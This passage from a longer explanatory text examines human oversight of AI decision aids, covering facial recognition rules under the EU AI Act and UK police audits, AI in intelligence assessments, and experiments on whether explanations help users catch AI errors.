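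Omnilert and the district's superintendent both said the system had worked as intended, since it had raised an alert for people to check. That is true of the software, but not of the procedures for handling its alerts. When several people can act on an alert, they all need to see its current status, such as "unreviewed", "confirmed" or "cancelled", and who decided it and when. A cancellation should also go to everyone who received the alert, and require a reply from anyone who might already have called the police.

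### The EU's two-person check

The EU's AI Act addresses such errors in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people by comparing them with a database, typically from a distance and without their involvement. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement will apply from December 2027, like the Act's other duties for listed high-risk uses.

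The Act's requirement that more than one person check a match does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who she claims to be. One officer at a passport desk can therefore decide alone whether a traveller matches her passport. If the same camera also searches a watchlist for her face, the requirement can apply to that search.

A second check can remove most of the remaining errors if it is independent. Two people who each accept 14% of false matches would both accept only about 2%. They would also reject more correct matches, because if each wrongly rejects 6%, at least one of them would reject about 12%. In practice, two people are likely to make the same mistake about the same pair of lookalikes, and the second may agree just because she can see that a colleague has confirmed the match. A recital to the Act suggests that recording the two verifications in the system's logs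 could be enough, but a record that two people clicked "confirm" is weak evidence that both of them looked.

The requirement for a second check has a broad exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the settings where officials are most likely to use remote identification, and where a mistake can lead to someone being detained. The best argument for the exception is that an officer watching a live camera can't wait for a colleague while a suspect walks away. But urgency justifies skipping the check before a brief stop much more than before an arrest, so a national law could waive it for brief stops and still require it for arrests.

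Other parts of the Act still apply when a country uses the exception. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output of a remote identification system. The Act also bans live identification for law enforcement in public places, with exceptions such as finding abducted people, preventing an imminent attack and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. These uses normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The officer must still decide whether a particular alert is correct, and the approval does not help with that.

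### Audits and inspections of British police

The AI Act does not bind the UK, where police use of face recognition has grown quickly without a specific law. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live face recognition as of March 2026, according to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The Police National Database, which forces use for retrospective searches, holds more than 16.5 million facial records. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) cites an analysis by the consultancy Leapwise Advisory, which counted 613 live deployments and 13.3 million scanned faces between 2015 and September 2025. That is an average of about 22,000 faces per deployment, so the 100,000 in the station example would take four or five deployments.

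The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked the public what mattered most in regulating this technology. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that 53% named accuracy, 35% proper training for officers and 33% safeguards against bias.

*Facial recognition in policing*, published by the UK regulator, the ICO, in August 2026, covers five audits that led to 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. Forces generally had a documented lawful basis and were careful not to use more data than they needed in live deployments. They urgently needed to improve senior oversight, staff training and record-keeping, and they also needed to check that their systems were accurate and fair. Retrospective searches did worse in the audits than live cameras. According to Biometric Update's *UK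 ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

London's Metropolitan Police came next, in November. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 11 recommendations on live cameras and 18 on retrospective searches, including three the ICO marked urgent. The force neither officially recorded how many staff had completed training on live face recognition nor refreshed that training. It still received a "reasonable" rating for both technologies. These ratings cover compliance with data protection law, so a force could earn a good one even if its officers misjudged what an alert means.

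HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published an inspection of retrospective facial recognition searches in November. Its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, reports that less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors as calling the results "intelligence rather than evidence". The inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software and taken inappropriate action.

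A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the misunderstanding is common. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that 779 users of the national database responded, about 13% of those eligible. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the past year. Respondents may differ from users who didn't respond, but they were trained users of the database, and the detectives who receive their results may know less. A line stating "Possible match. Not evidence of identity. Corroborate before arrest" would be easy to add to every result.

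Investigators also need to know what match threshold the software uses. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. Police leaders raised the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches. They told chief constables about the change in November 2024, but lowered the threshold later that month after forces described how the change had affected their work. A lower threshold gives investigators more leads, including more false ones, which fall more heavily on certain groups. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether this bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, which is unsurprising because they also found that forces kept inconsistent records and often couldn't show what the searches had achieved.

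#### The government's plans of November 2026

The UK government announced new laws on facial recognition on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police could use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence, for example where officers believe wanted people may be present. Any technology police use would need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The government will also write a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses such as shops.

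The intelligence requirement could make alerts more reliable, as well as limit how many people the police scan. If officers deploy cameras only where they have reason to expect wanted people, a larger share of passers-by will be on the list, and the share of correct alerts will rise from the figure in the bottom row of the station table towards the figure in the top row.

The Home Office also plans to start offering police forces a new algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027, and describes the algorithm as highly accurate and without bias. A better algorithm would reduce false matches, but it would not correct an investigator's belief that a match is evidence, and might strengthen that belief. The announcement doesn't specify what officers must see with an alert or what police must tell someone they have wrongly stopped. The code of practice should specify both.

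### Intelligence analysts and the officials they advise

Unlike a face match, many intelligence questions have no answer anyone can check. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's defence science laboratory, calls them mysteries and gives the example of a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. The laboratory found it hard to measure whether AI helped analysts, partly because people rarely learn what would have happened had they decided differently, and partly because often too few analysts were available for a statistically meaningful experiment.

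Researchers have therefore relied mostly on asking people. Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, collected incidents in which intelligence staff had gained or lost trust in an AI system. Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. These findings do not show whether the changes in trust were justified.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published two studies of what people in this field need to know. The 2022 study, by Anna Knack and colleagues, focused on analysts and drew on consultations with people involved in the work. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* summarises its conclusions. Machine learning could help analysts sort and prioritise large volumes of data, but explanations of it tended to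 be mathematical. The researchers recommended fitting explanations to the reader's expertise, because data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different ones. They also wanted analysts to help test prototypes, and agencies to agree on common terms for describing machine learning.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the people who receive analysts' reports. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned the study. The researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other government officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, using assessments based on invented outputs from a plausible AI classifier, and observed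 what the officials needed before they would act.

The officials examined the AI-based findings much more closely than they would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm the results. They had more confidence in AI to detect an event than to establish its cause. They considered AI findings useful for starting an investigation but insufficient on their own for a high-stakes decision.

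This distinction between events and causes makes sense. Suppose a classifier reports that 400 social media accounts posted the same false claim about polling stations within ten minutes. An analyst can check that by reading the posts. If the classifier also attributes the campaign to a foreign government, she needs evidence from outside the data, such as payment records or an intercepted message, because a pattern in the posts may fit several culprits, including one imitating another. However, the officials were responding to a single invented scenario, and nobody measured whether AI was better at detecting events.

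#### Layered explanations

Technical knowledge varied widely among the 16 officials. Those who knew more led the discussion and asked for details of how the models had been trained and tested, which excluded others from parts of the conversation. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend explaining AI findings in layers. The main assessment should make sense to a reader with no technical background. A technical annex on the system's performance and limits should be available on request, and officials should be able to attend a short expert briefing just before a major decision. For the 400 accounts, the layers might look like this:

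| Layer | Reader | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Every official | "A coordinated campaign is likely. We do not yet know who is behind it. An AI tool found the accounts, and analysts read a sample of the posts." |
| Annex | Officials who want more detail | Error rates, the source of the training data and how the tool performed in earlier elections |
| Briefing | Officials about to decide | An expert answers questions, including what the tool could have missed |

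Most of the risk lies in the top layer, because many readers will read nothing else. The study proposes that analysts reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine them into one rating of statistical confidence. The rating would help them choose terms from the UK's Probability Yardstick, on which "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75%. A single rating suits busy ministers, but it can hide a fact that should change their minds. If the classifier did well in English but the 400 accounts post in Welsh, its good average record is irrelevant. The top layer therefore has to include the warning about language, even if it leaves out the error rates.

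The same problem has arisen without AI. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key judgements did not properly reflect the limitations of the intelligence behind them. UK analysts now have common standards that respond to his review, and the study proposes adding standard wording for the limits of AI.

Analysts need not mention every use of AI. Most of those consulted thought that a final report should generally say only that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for judging the tool. Details about a tool may also lead readers to give it too much weight. The researchers think a mention matters more when a conclusion depends on the AI output, and want formal guidance on when one is needed. Refusing to use AI also has risks, because analysts who can't process all the available data may miss a threat.

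For officials who cannot assess a model themselves, the study proposes a formal accreditation programme with minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and records of bias. Each organisation would still test whether a system suits a particular problem. A single approval would not be enough because models can become less accurate over time, as 91% of machine learning models did in research the study cites.

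Hughes and colleagues also expect officials to want less assurance as they grow more comfortable with AI, and say briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Comfort is a poor reason to end briefings, because officials can become comfortable with a tool by seeing its results every week, whether or not anybody has confirmed them. Test results and a record of checked predictions would be better reasons.

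### What affected people can find out

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the AI Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give the person clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For example, a traveller held for two hours after a false watchlist match could ask for an explanation if her case met these conditions.

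A satisfactory answer might be that software flagged her as resembling a wanted person, an officer compared the photographs and agreed, and a fingerprint check then cleared her. Article 86 doesn't clearly entitle her to the match score or to an explanation of which features produced it. The border agency may not have such an explanation, because the provider must supply means of explaining outputs only where applicable.

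The right also doesn't cover people whom a camera scans without any decision following, or listed systems that manage critical infrastructure. EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this may limit its practical effect, because the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already contains a similar right. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The most basic limit in surveillance is that people have to know about a decision before they can ask about it.

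An accurate system can also treat people unjustly. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* suggests that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing as the technology improves, while broader concerns about whether its use is justified will remain. For example, a protester whom police correctly identify at a lawful march cannot complain of an error, so she needs to know why she was on the watchlist.

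#### The passenger-data ruling

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered how far authorities may go in assessing people without their knowledge. The case, C-817/19, began when a Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law on airline passenger records. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking details such as names, routes and means of payment to a national unit, which compares them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals.

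The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Because the directive requires pre-determined criteria, the Court held that it rules out self-learning systems that can change those criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. The Court also objected that such systems are opaque. If nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the officer who must review each result individually has no basis for doing so, and the passenger may be unable to show in court that the result was discriminatory.

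Review was needed in practice. According to figures the Court cited, individual review found that at least five out of six people whom the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly matched. The station camera had a similar share of false matches on the day when only two listed people passed it.

The ruling's scope is somewhat uncertain. Most machine learning models do not change after their developers release them, so a unit might argue that a fixed model uses pre-determined criteria. The Court's wording about systems that modify themselves supports this argument, but the Court's reasoning about opacity counts against it, because an officer can't review an incomprehensible result any better when the model is fixed. The ruling also interprets only one directive, so it doesn't automatically bar opaque models from other police work.

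### Secrecy and independent inspection

Agencies have good reasons for keeping some of this information from the public. If smugglers learn that a system looks for one-way tickets bought with cash, they will buy return tickets by card. Telling a suspect that he is on a watchlist can end an investigation, and explaining a threat rating may expose the informant or intercepted call behind it. Even truthfully telling someone that he is not on a list is a problem, because refusing to answer the next person would then reveal that the next person is on it.

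These reasons apply to criteria, sources and names, but not to error rates. A fugitive gains little from learning that one alert in seven is right, while the officer, a judge and the public all need to know it. They also don't justify hiding a warning from the officer who must act, if the agency can write it without naming a source. For example, "Based on one report, two years old" warns the officer to be careful while protecting the informant.

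When information must stay secret, the usual solution is to let courts and inspectors examine it. The Court of Justice took this approach in the passenger-data case. A passenger need not see the criteria while the authorities are handling her case, but she must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake.

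Inspectors with access can find faults and publish them without revealing methods. For example, the committee that oversees the Dutch intelligence services reported in 2022 that the services had not done enough to meet their duty of care when intercepting cable traffic. Inspection can also cover thousands of people who would never have known to complain.

Secret review by judges and inspectors has several weaknesses. A judge who hears only the agency's side may not think of an innocent explanation that the affected person would have offered at once. In closed hearings, Britain gives some people a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, but the advocate generally can't discuss the secret material with them. Judges and inspectors also need technical help. If even a model's developers can't explain its results, full access to the model won't give reviewers the reasons for a result,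 and they will have to test it on known cases.

Inspection also requires records and someone to read them. British police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their retrospective face searches. According to National Police Chiefs' Council figures reported by LBC, two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't access the database, and 22 sent incomplete information or none. Only 12 of the 43 forces could therefore show that they had done the checks that the case for secrecy relies on.

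## What explanations do to users' decisions

Some rules for AI are based on the assumption that people will catch bad recommendations if they can see the reasons for them. One example is the US exemption for clinical software that lets doctors review the reasons for its recommendations. Across many experiments testing this assumption, explanations usually did not help people reject wrong advice.

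### How an explanation is supposed to catch an error

Suppose an overlay correctly shows that a false match rests on the heavy glasses in both pictures. For the overlay to help, the officer has to:

1. look at it;
2. realise that glasses are a poor reason to think two people are the same;
3. reject the match;
4. find the right answer without the software, for example by asking the traveller to take the glasses off and comparing the faces again.

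People often don't examine the explanations and sources that AI systems give them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10 to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked the source links that came with AI answers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that judging every explanation takes too much effort, so people form a general view of the system's competence and act on that.

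An officer who does study the overlay may see nothing wrong with it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that an AI system can make a bad decision for a believable reason. In its example, a program rates a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Similarly, an overlay might mark the eyes and noses of two different people who happen to look alike in those features.

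A result can be right even when the reason given for it is bad. The traveller with the glasses may be who she claims to be, and an officer who rejects the match because of the overlay would then delay an innocent person. Even an officer who is right to reject the match still has to compare the faces herself, which people often do badly.

### Seeing the formula and missing the bathrooms

More detail can distract people from the case in front of them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for both groups, so any difference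 in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a simple formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow the model more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. Everyone then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Although the formula showed the cause of the error, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

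A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The researchers suspected that the numbers had kept people from noticing the odd apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some of the 800 participants a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and those with the formula no longer did significantly worse than those without it.

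The experiments suggest that a border officer may gain more from being told that a photograph is nine years old than from a detailed account of how the software compares faces. They covered only one kind of model and one familiar task, so they don't prove that formulas always distract people.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians have also missed a visible flaw. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause, and without AI they were right 73% of the time.

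The clinicians then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of them also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the biased models marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

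| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps appeared to recover about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The maps may therefore have helped modestly, but they very probably did not make up the whole loss. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating. A clinician who has never learned that a highlighted rib can mean the model is faulty has little reason to treat it as a warning.

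### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can also make people accept advice more often, whether or not it is right. This can look like an improvement if the AI is much more accurate than the user. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With such a gap, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy.

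In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw explanations, either highlighted text or short written arguments.

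On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer did no better, at 88%. Explanations written by one of the researchers did not significantly improve on automatic ones.

This average combined two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. These effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI is right in 84 of 100 cases, and explanations make people accept 2 percentage points more of its right answers and 10 points more of its wrong ones. People gain about 1.7 right answers from the first change and lose 1.6 from the second. Total accuracy barely changes, but people catch fewer of the AI errors they were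 there to catch.

For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less.

An experiment that includes only correct advice cannot show whether explanations lead users to follow wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations made participants more accurate, but all the advice was correct. A persuasive explanation with no useful content could have had the same effect.

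### Newer studies of heat maps and language models

Newer evidence on heat maps is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies at low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

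Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on when people check chatbots' answers, describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong. In another 2024 study, people who answered medical questions with AI checked facts less and did worse. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject predictions from a model that is much more accurate than humans, even when it explains them.

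#### Explanations compared with evidence

In an experiment published in January 2026, Warren and colleagues studied whether people do better with the underlying evidence. They asked 208 crowd workers to judge the output of a fact-checking system. Each person saw eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The screen showed the system's verdict, its certainty, and two documents that opened with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants had five minutes to accept the verdict or call for more research.

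| Explanation | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations therefore seem to have replaced some of the checking, but did not clearly make decisions worse.

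Every participant could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions. It does show that people will look at evidence when it is one click away on the same screen. But participants didn't always judge the evidence well. The researchers had hidden the sources, and some participants treated a document as more credible because it contained statistics.

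#### Quiz players and their AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. On some questions, an agent could answer for the team on its own, and the players could mute it if they stopped trusting it. On others, the players gave an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

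Human and AI knowledge complemented each other. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the players' first answers and 59.4% for an agent picked at random. The teams switched from a right answer to an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where this could happen, and failed to adopt an agent's right answer in 3.9%.

Explanations seem to have played a small part in this success. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what players mentioned when they revised an answer. Players cited agreement between agents in 55% of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35%, and an explanation in 4%. An explanation could have influenced players who never mentioned it, and teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players also favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated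 the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right.

Players found it hard to decide when to stop delegating. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting agents, but only 9% of the decisions to mute came at the best moment and 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost the team points. The players could see during the game which of an agent's answers were wrong. A police force that rarely learns whether its software was right would probably take longer to switch it off.

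### When explanations help

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance depends partly on how much effort users choose to spend. A user can accept the AI's advice, check it with the explanation, or do the task alone. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than the alternatives.

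For example, suppose face-matching software is wrong once in 100 cases, and an officer considers a mistake as bad as losing 20 minutes of work. If she accepts every result, mistakes are as bad as losing an average of 12 seconds per case. A reliable check is therefore worth making if it takes 5 seconds, but not if it takes 30. If she can compare the faces herself in 5 seconds, an explanation that takes as long to check saves her no time.

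Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. A written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", did not reduce it, because following the list through the maze took too much work. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, people over-relied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

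The maze paths were unusually good explanations because they always revealed the error. They also had to be relevant to whether the answer was right. Fok and Weld emphasise this condition, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the user verify the answer. A sentence from a trusted source that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm verifies the answer "Ulm", even if the system didn't use that sentence to find it. For a single decision, they consider being able to verify the answer more important than whether the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached it.

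Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had appeared, so the results could have influenced the classification.

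#### The officer and the controller

An overlay on a face match meets neither condition. To check whether the marked eyes match, the officer has to compare the faces herself, which is the task the software was supposed to make easier. Even if she decides the eyes match, she still doesn't know whether the two pictures show the same person.

A fingerprint stored in the passport's chip would be more useful, because it takes seconds to check and is evidence of identity separate from the face. An explanation of the match could occasionally help too. If the software pointed out a mole that appears in only one picture, the officer could look for it at once, though the traveller might have covered it with make-up or had it removed.

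The air traffic controller is in a better position because she can check a suggested turn faster than she could work one out herself. If two airliners are approaching each other from 60 nautical miles apart and one immediately turns 20 degrees to the right, they will pass about 10 nautical miles apart, twice the required minimum. A display that draws both future tracks lets her see this in a few seconds, along with any third aircraft in the way.

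The controller can use the drawing to verify that the turn is safe if the forecast wind is right, but not that it is the best choice. Fok and Weld expect the same problem in a maze where people must find the nearest of three exits, because a path to one exit doesn't show whether another is nearer. To judge whether a left turn would be better, the controller would have to see that track as well. With only a minute left, a safe turn is good enough, and she may not have time for a second drawing.

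### Remedies and their costs

If people don't engage with explanations, designers can try to make them think before they accept an AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

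Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient, with these three forcing designs combined.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

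The forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. Accuracy on the meals where the AI was wrong rose by 19 points, but it was still much lower than among people who had no AI. These meals were a quarter of the total, so that gain alone should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, so people must have lost roughly 5 points on the meals where the AI was right.

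Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and liking were slightly lower for the forcing designs, but not significantly. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more. When the AI was wrong, only this group improved significantly at the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, and they still succeeded only 11% of the time.

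At passport control, a forced 30-second wait for each result would lengthen a typical check by roughly half or more. Delaying only weak matches would add much less time. If one match in 20 is weak, the average traveller would wait an extra 1.5 seconds. However, the delay would then miss errors that the software scores highly.

The apartment experiments suggest that people notice unusual cases more easily if they make their own estimate before they see the model. This requires a full human judgement every time, so it suits a doctor with an hour to make a diagnosis better than a controller with a minute to separate two aircraft. A first answer can also be hard to give up. When one of the two AI agents agreed with the quiz players' wrong first answer, the players did not adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

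A button for requesting advice takes almost no time to use and leaves the user in control, but overconfident users may never press it and would miss good advice.

**Second opinions.** When both agents gave the right answer, quiz teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the agents disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one agent was right. But when both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right one in more than 10% of cases. A second face-matching program would add little if its developers had trained it on similar photographs. A second officer adds staff costs and waiting time.

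A confidence score takes a second to read, and in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues it was as useful as a confidence score with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found that adding a confidence score to an explanation made no significant difference. Bansal and colleagues had calibrated their scores for the reviews, but the quiz agents' scores were not comparable with each other, and players who relied on them to choose an answer were right only 52% of the time. Developers therefore have to make the scores accurate.

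Bansal and colleagues also tried adapting the explanation to the AI's confidence. When confidence was low, the screen showed the case for each of the two most likely answers. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but this did not give them the knowledge to find better answers, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

### From crowd workers to experts

Most of these experiments used crowd workers because, as Buçinca and colleagues note, judges and clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit. The main result appears to hold for professionals, since heat maps did not protect clinicians from a biased model and added little for neurosurgeons. The size of the effect is less certain because experts differ from crowd workers.

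Experts have more knowledge to draw on when checking an answer. A cardiologist may see at once that a cited test result doesn't support a diagnosis, while a crowd worker would have to take it on trust. Experts also have more to lose from a mistake, and the bonus in the maze experiments suggests that higher stakes encourage checking. But the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues judged written cases, with no patient at risk. A nurse at the end of a long shift may also have less attention to spare than a volunteer at home.

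Skill at a task is also different from skill at using AI. In the quiz tournament, teams of middling ability struck the best balance between accepting and rejecting advice. Some strong teams ignored too much good advice, while some weak teams accepted too much bad advice. Experienced and new officers may therefore need different kinds of help.

The biggest difference between these studies and border work may be how often the AI is wrong. The AI was wrong in 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and half of the fact-checks. An officer whose software is wrong once in several hundred cases gets much less practice at catching errors and has less reason to look for them, so she may accept more of them than participants did. To find out whether an overlay helps, a border agency would have to test its own officers with real queues and errors about as rare as they are at work.

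## How trust and reliance are measured

To find out whether an overlay helps its officers, a border agency can ask them how much they trust the software, record what they do with its results, or use sensors to track their eyes or heart rate. These methods can produce conflicting findings about the same officer, and some common measures improve when she accepts more of the software's results, whether or not they are correct.

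### Trust questionnaires

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 questionnaires about trust in technology, as well as many single questions that researchers had written themselves. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues published the most widely used questionnaire in a 1998 US Air Force report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. A journal version followed in 2000.

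The researchers did not start from a theory of trust. They had people describe trust and judge how similar various words were, grouped the words into clusters, and derived 12 statements from them. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust and the other seven express trust. Examples include:

- "The system is deceptive"
- "I am wary of the system"
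- "The system is dependable"
- "I am familiar with the system"

To get one score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12.

The last example measures familiarity, which makes users comfortable with a system but is little evidence of whether the system works. If an officer's rating for this statement rises from 1 to 7 over her first year with the software, her overall score rises by half a point even if she has learned nothing about its accuracy.

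The HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website, grades questionnaires on how well their developers tested them and gives this one 46%. According to the database, the original paper does not define trust or report any reliability or validity tests. The researchers tested single words, and it is unclear whether they also tested the finished statements.

#### Positive and negative statements

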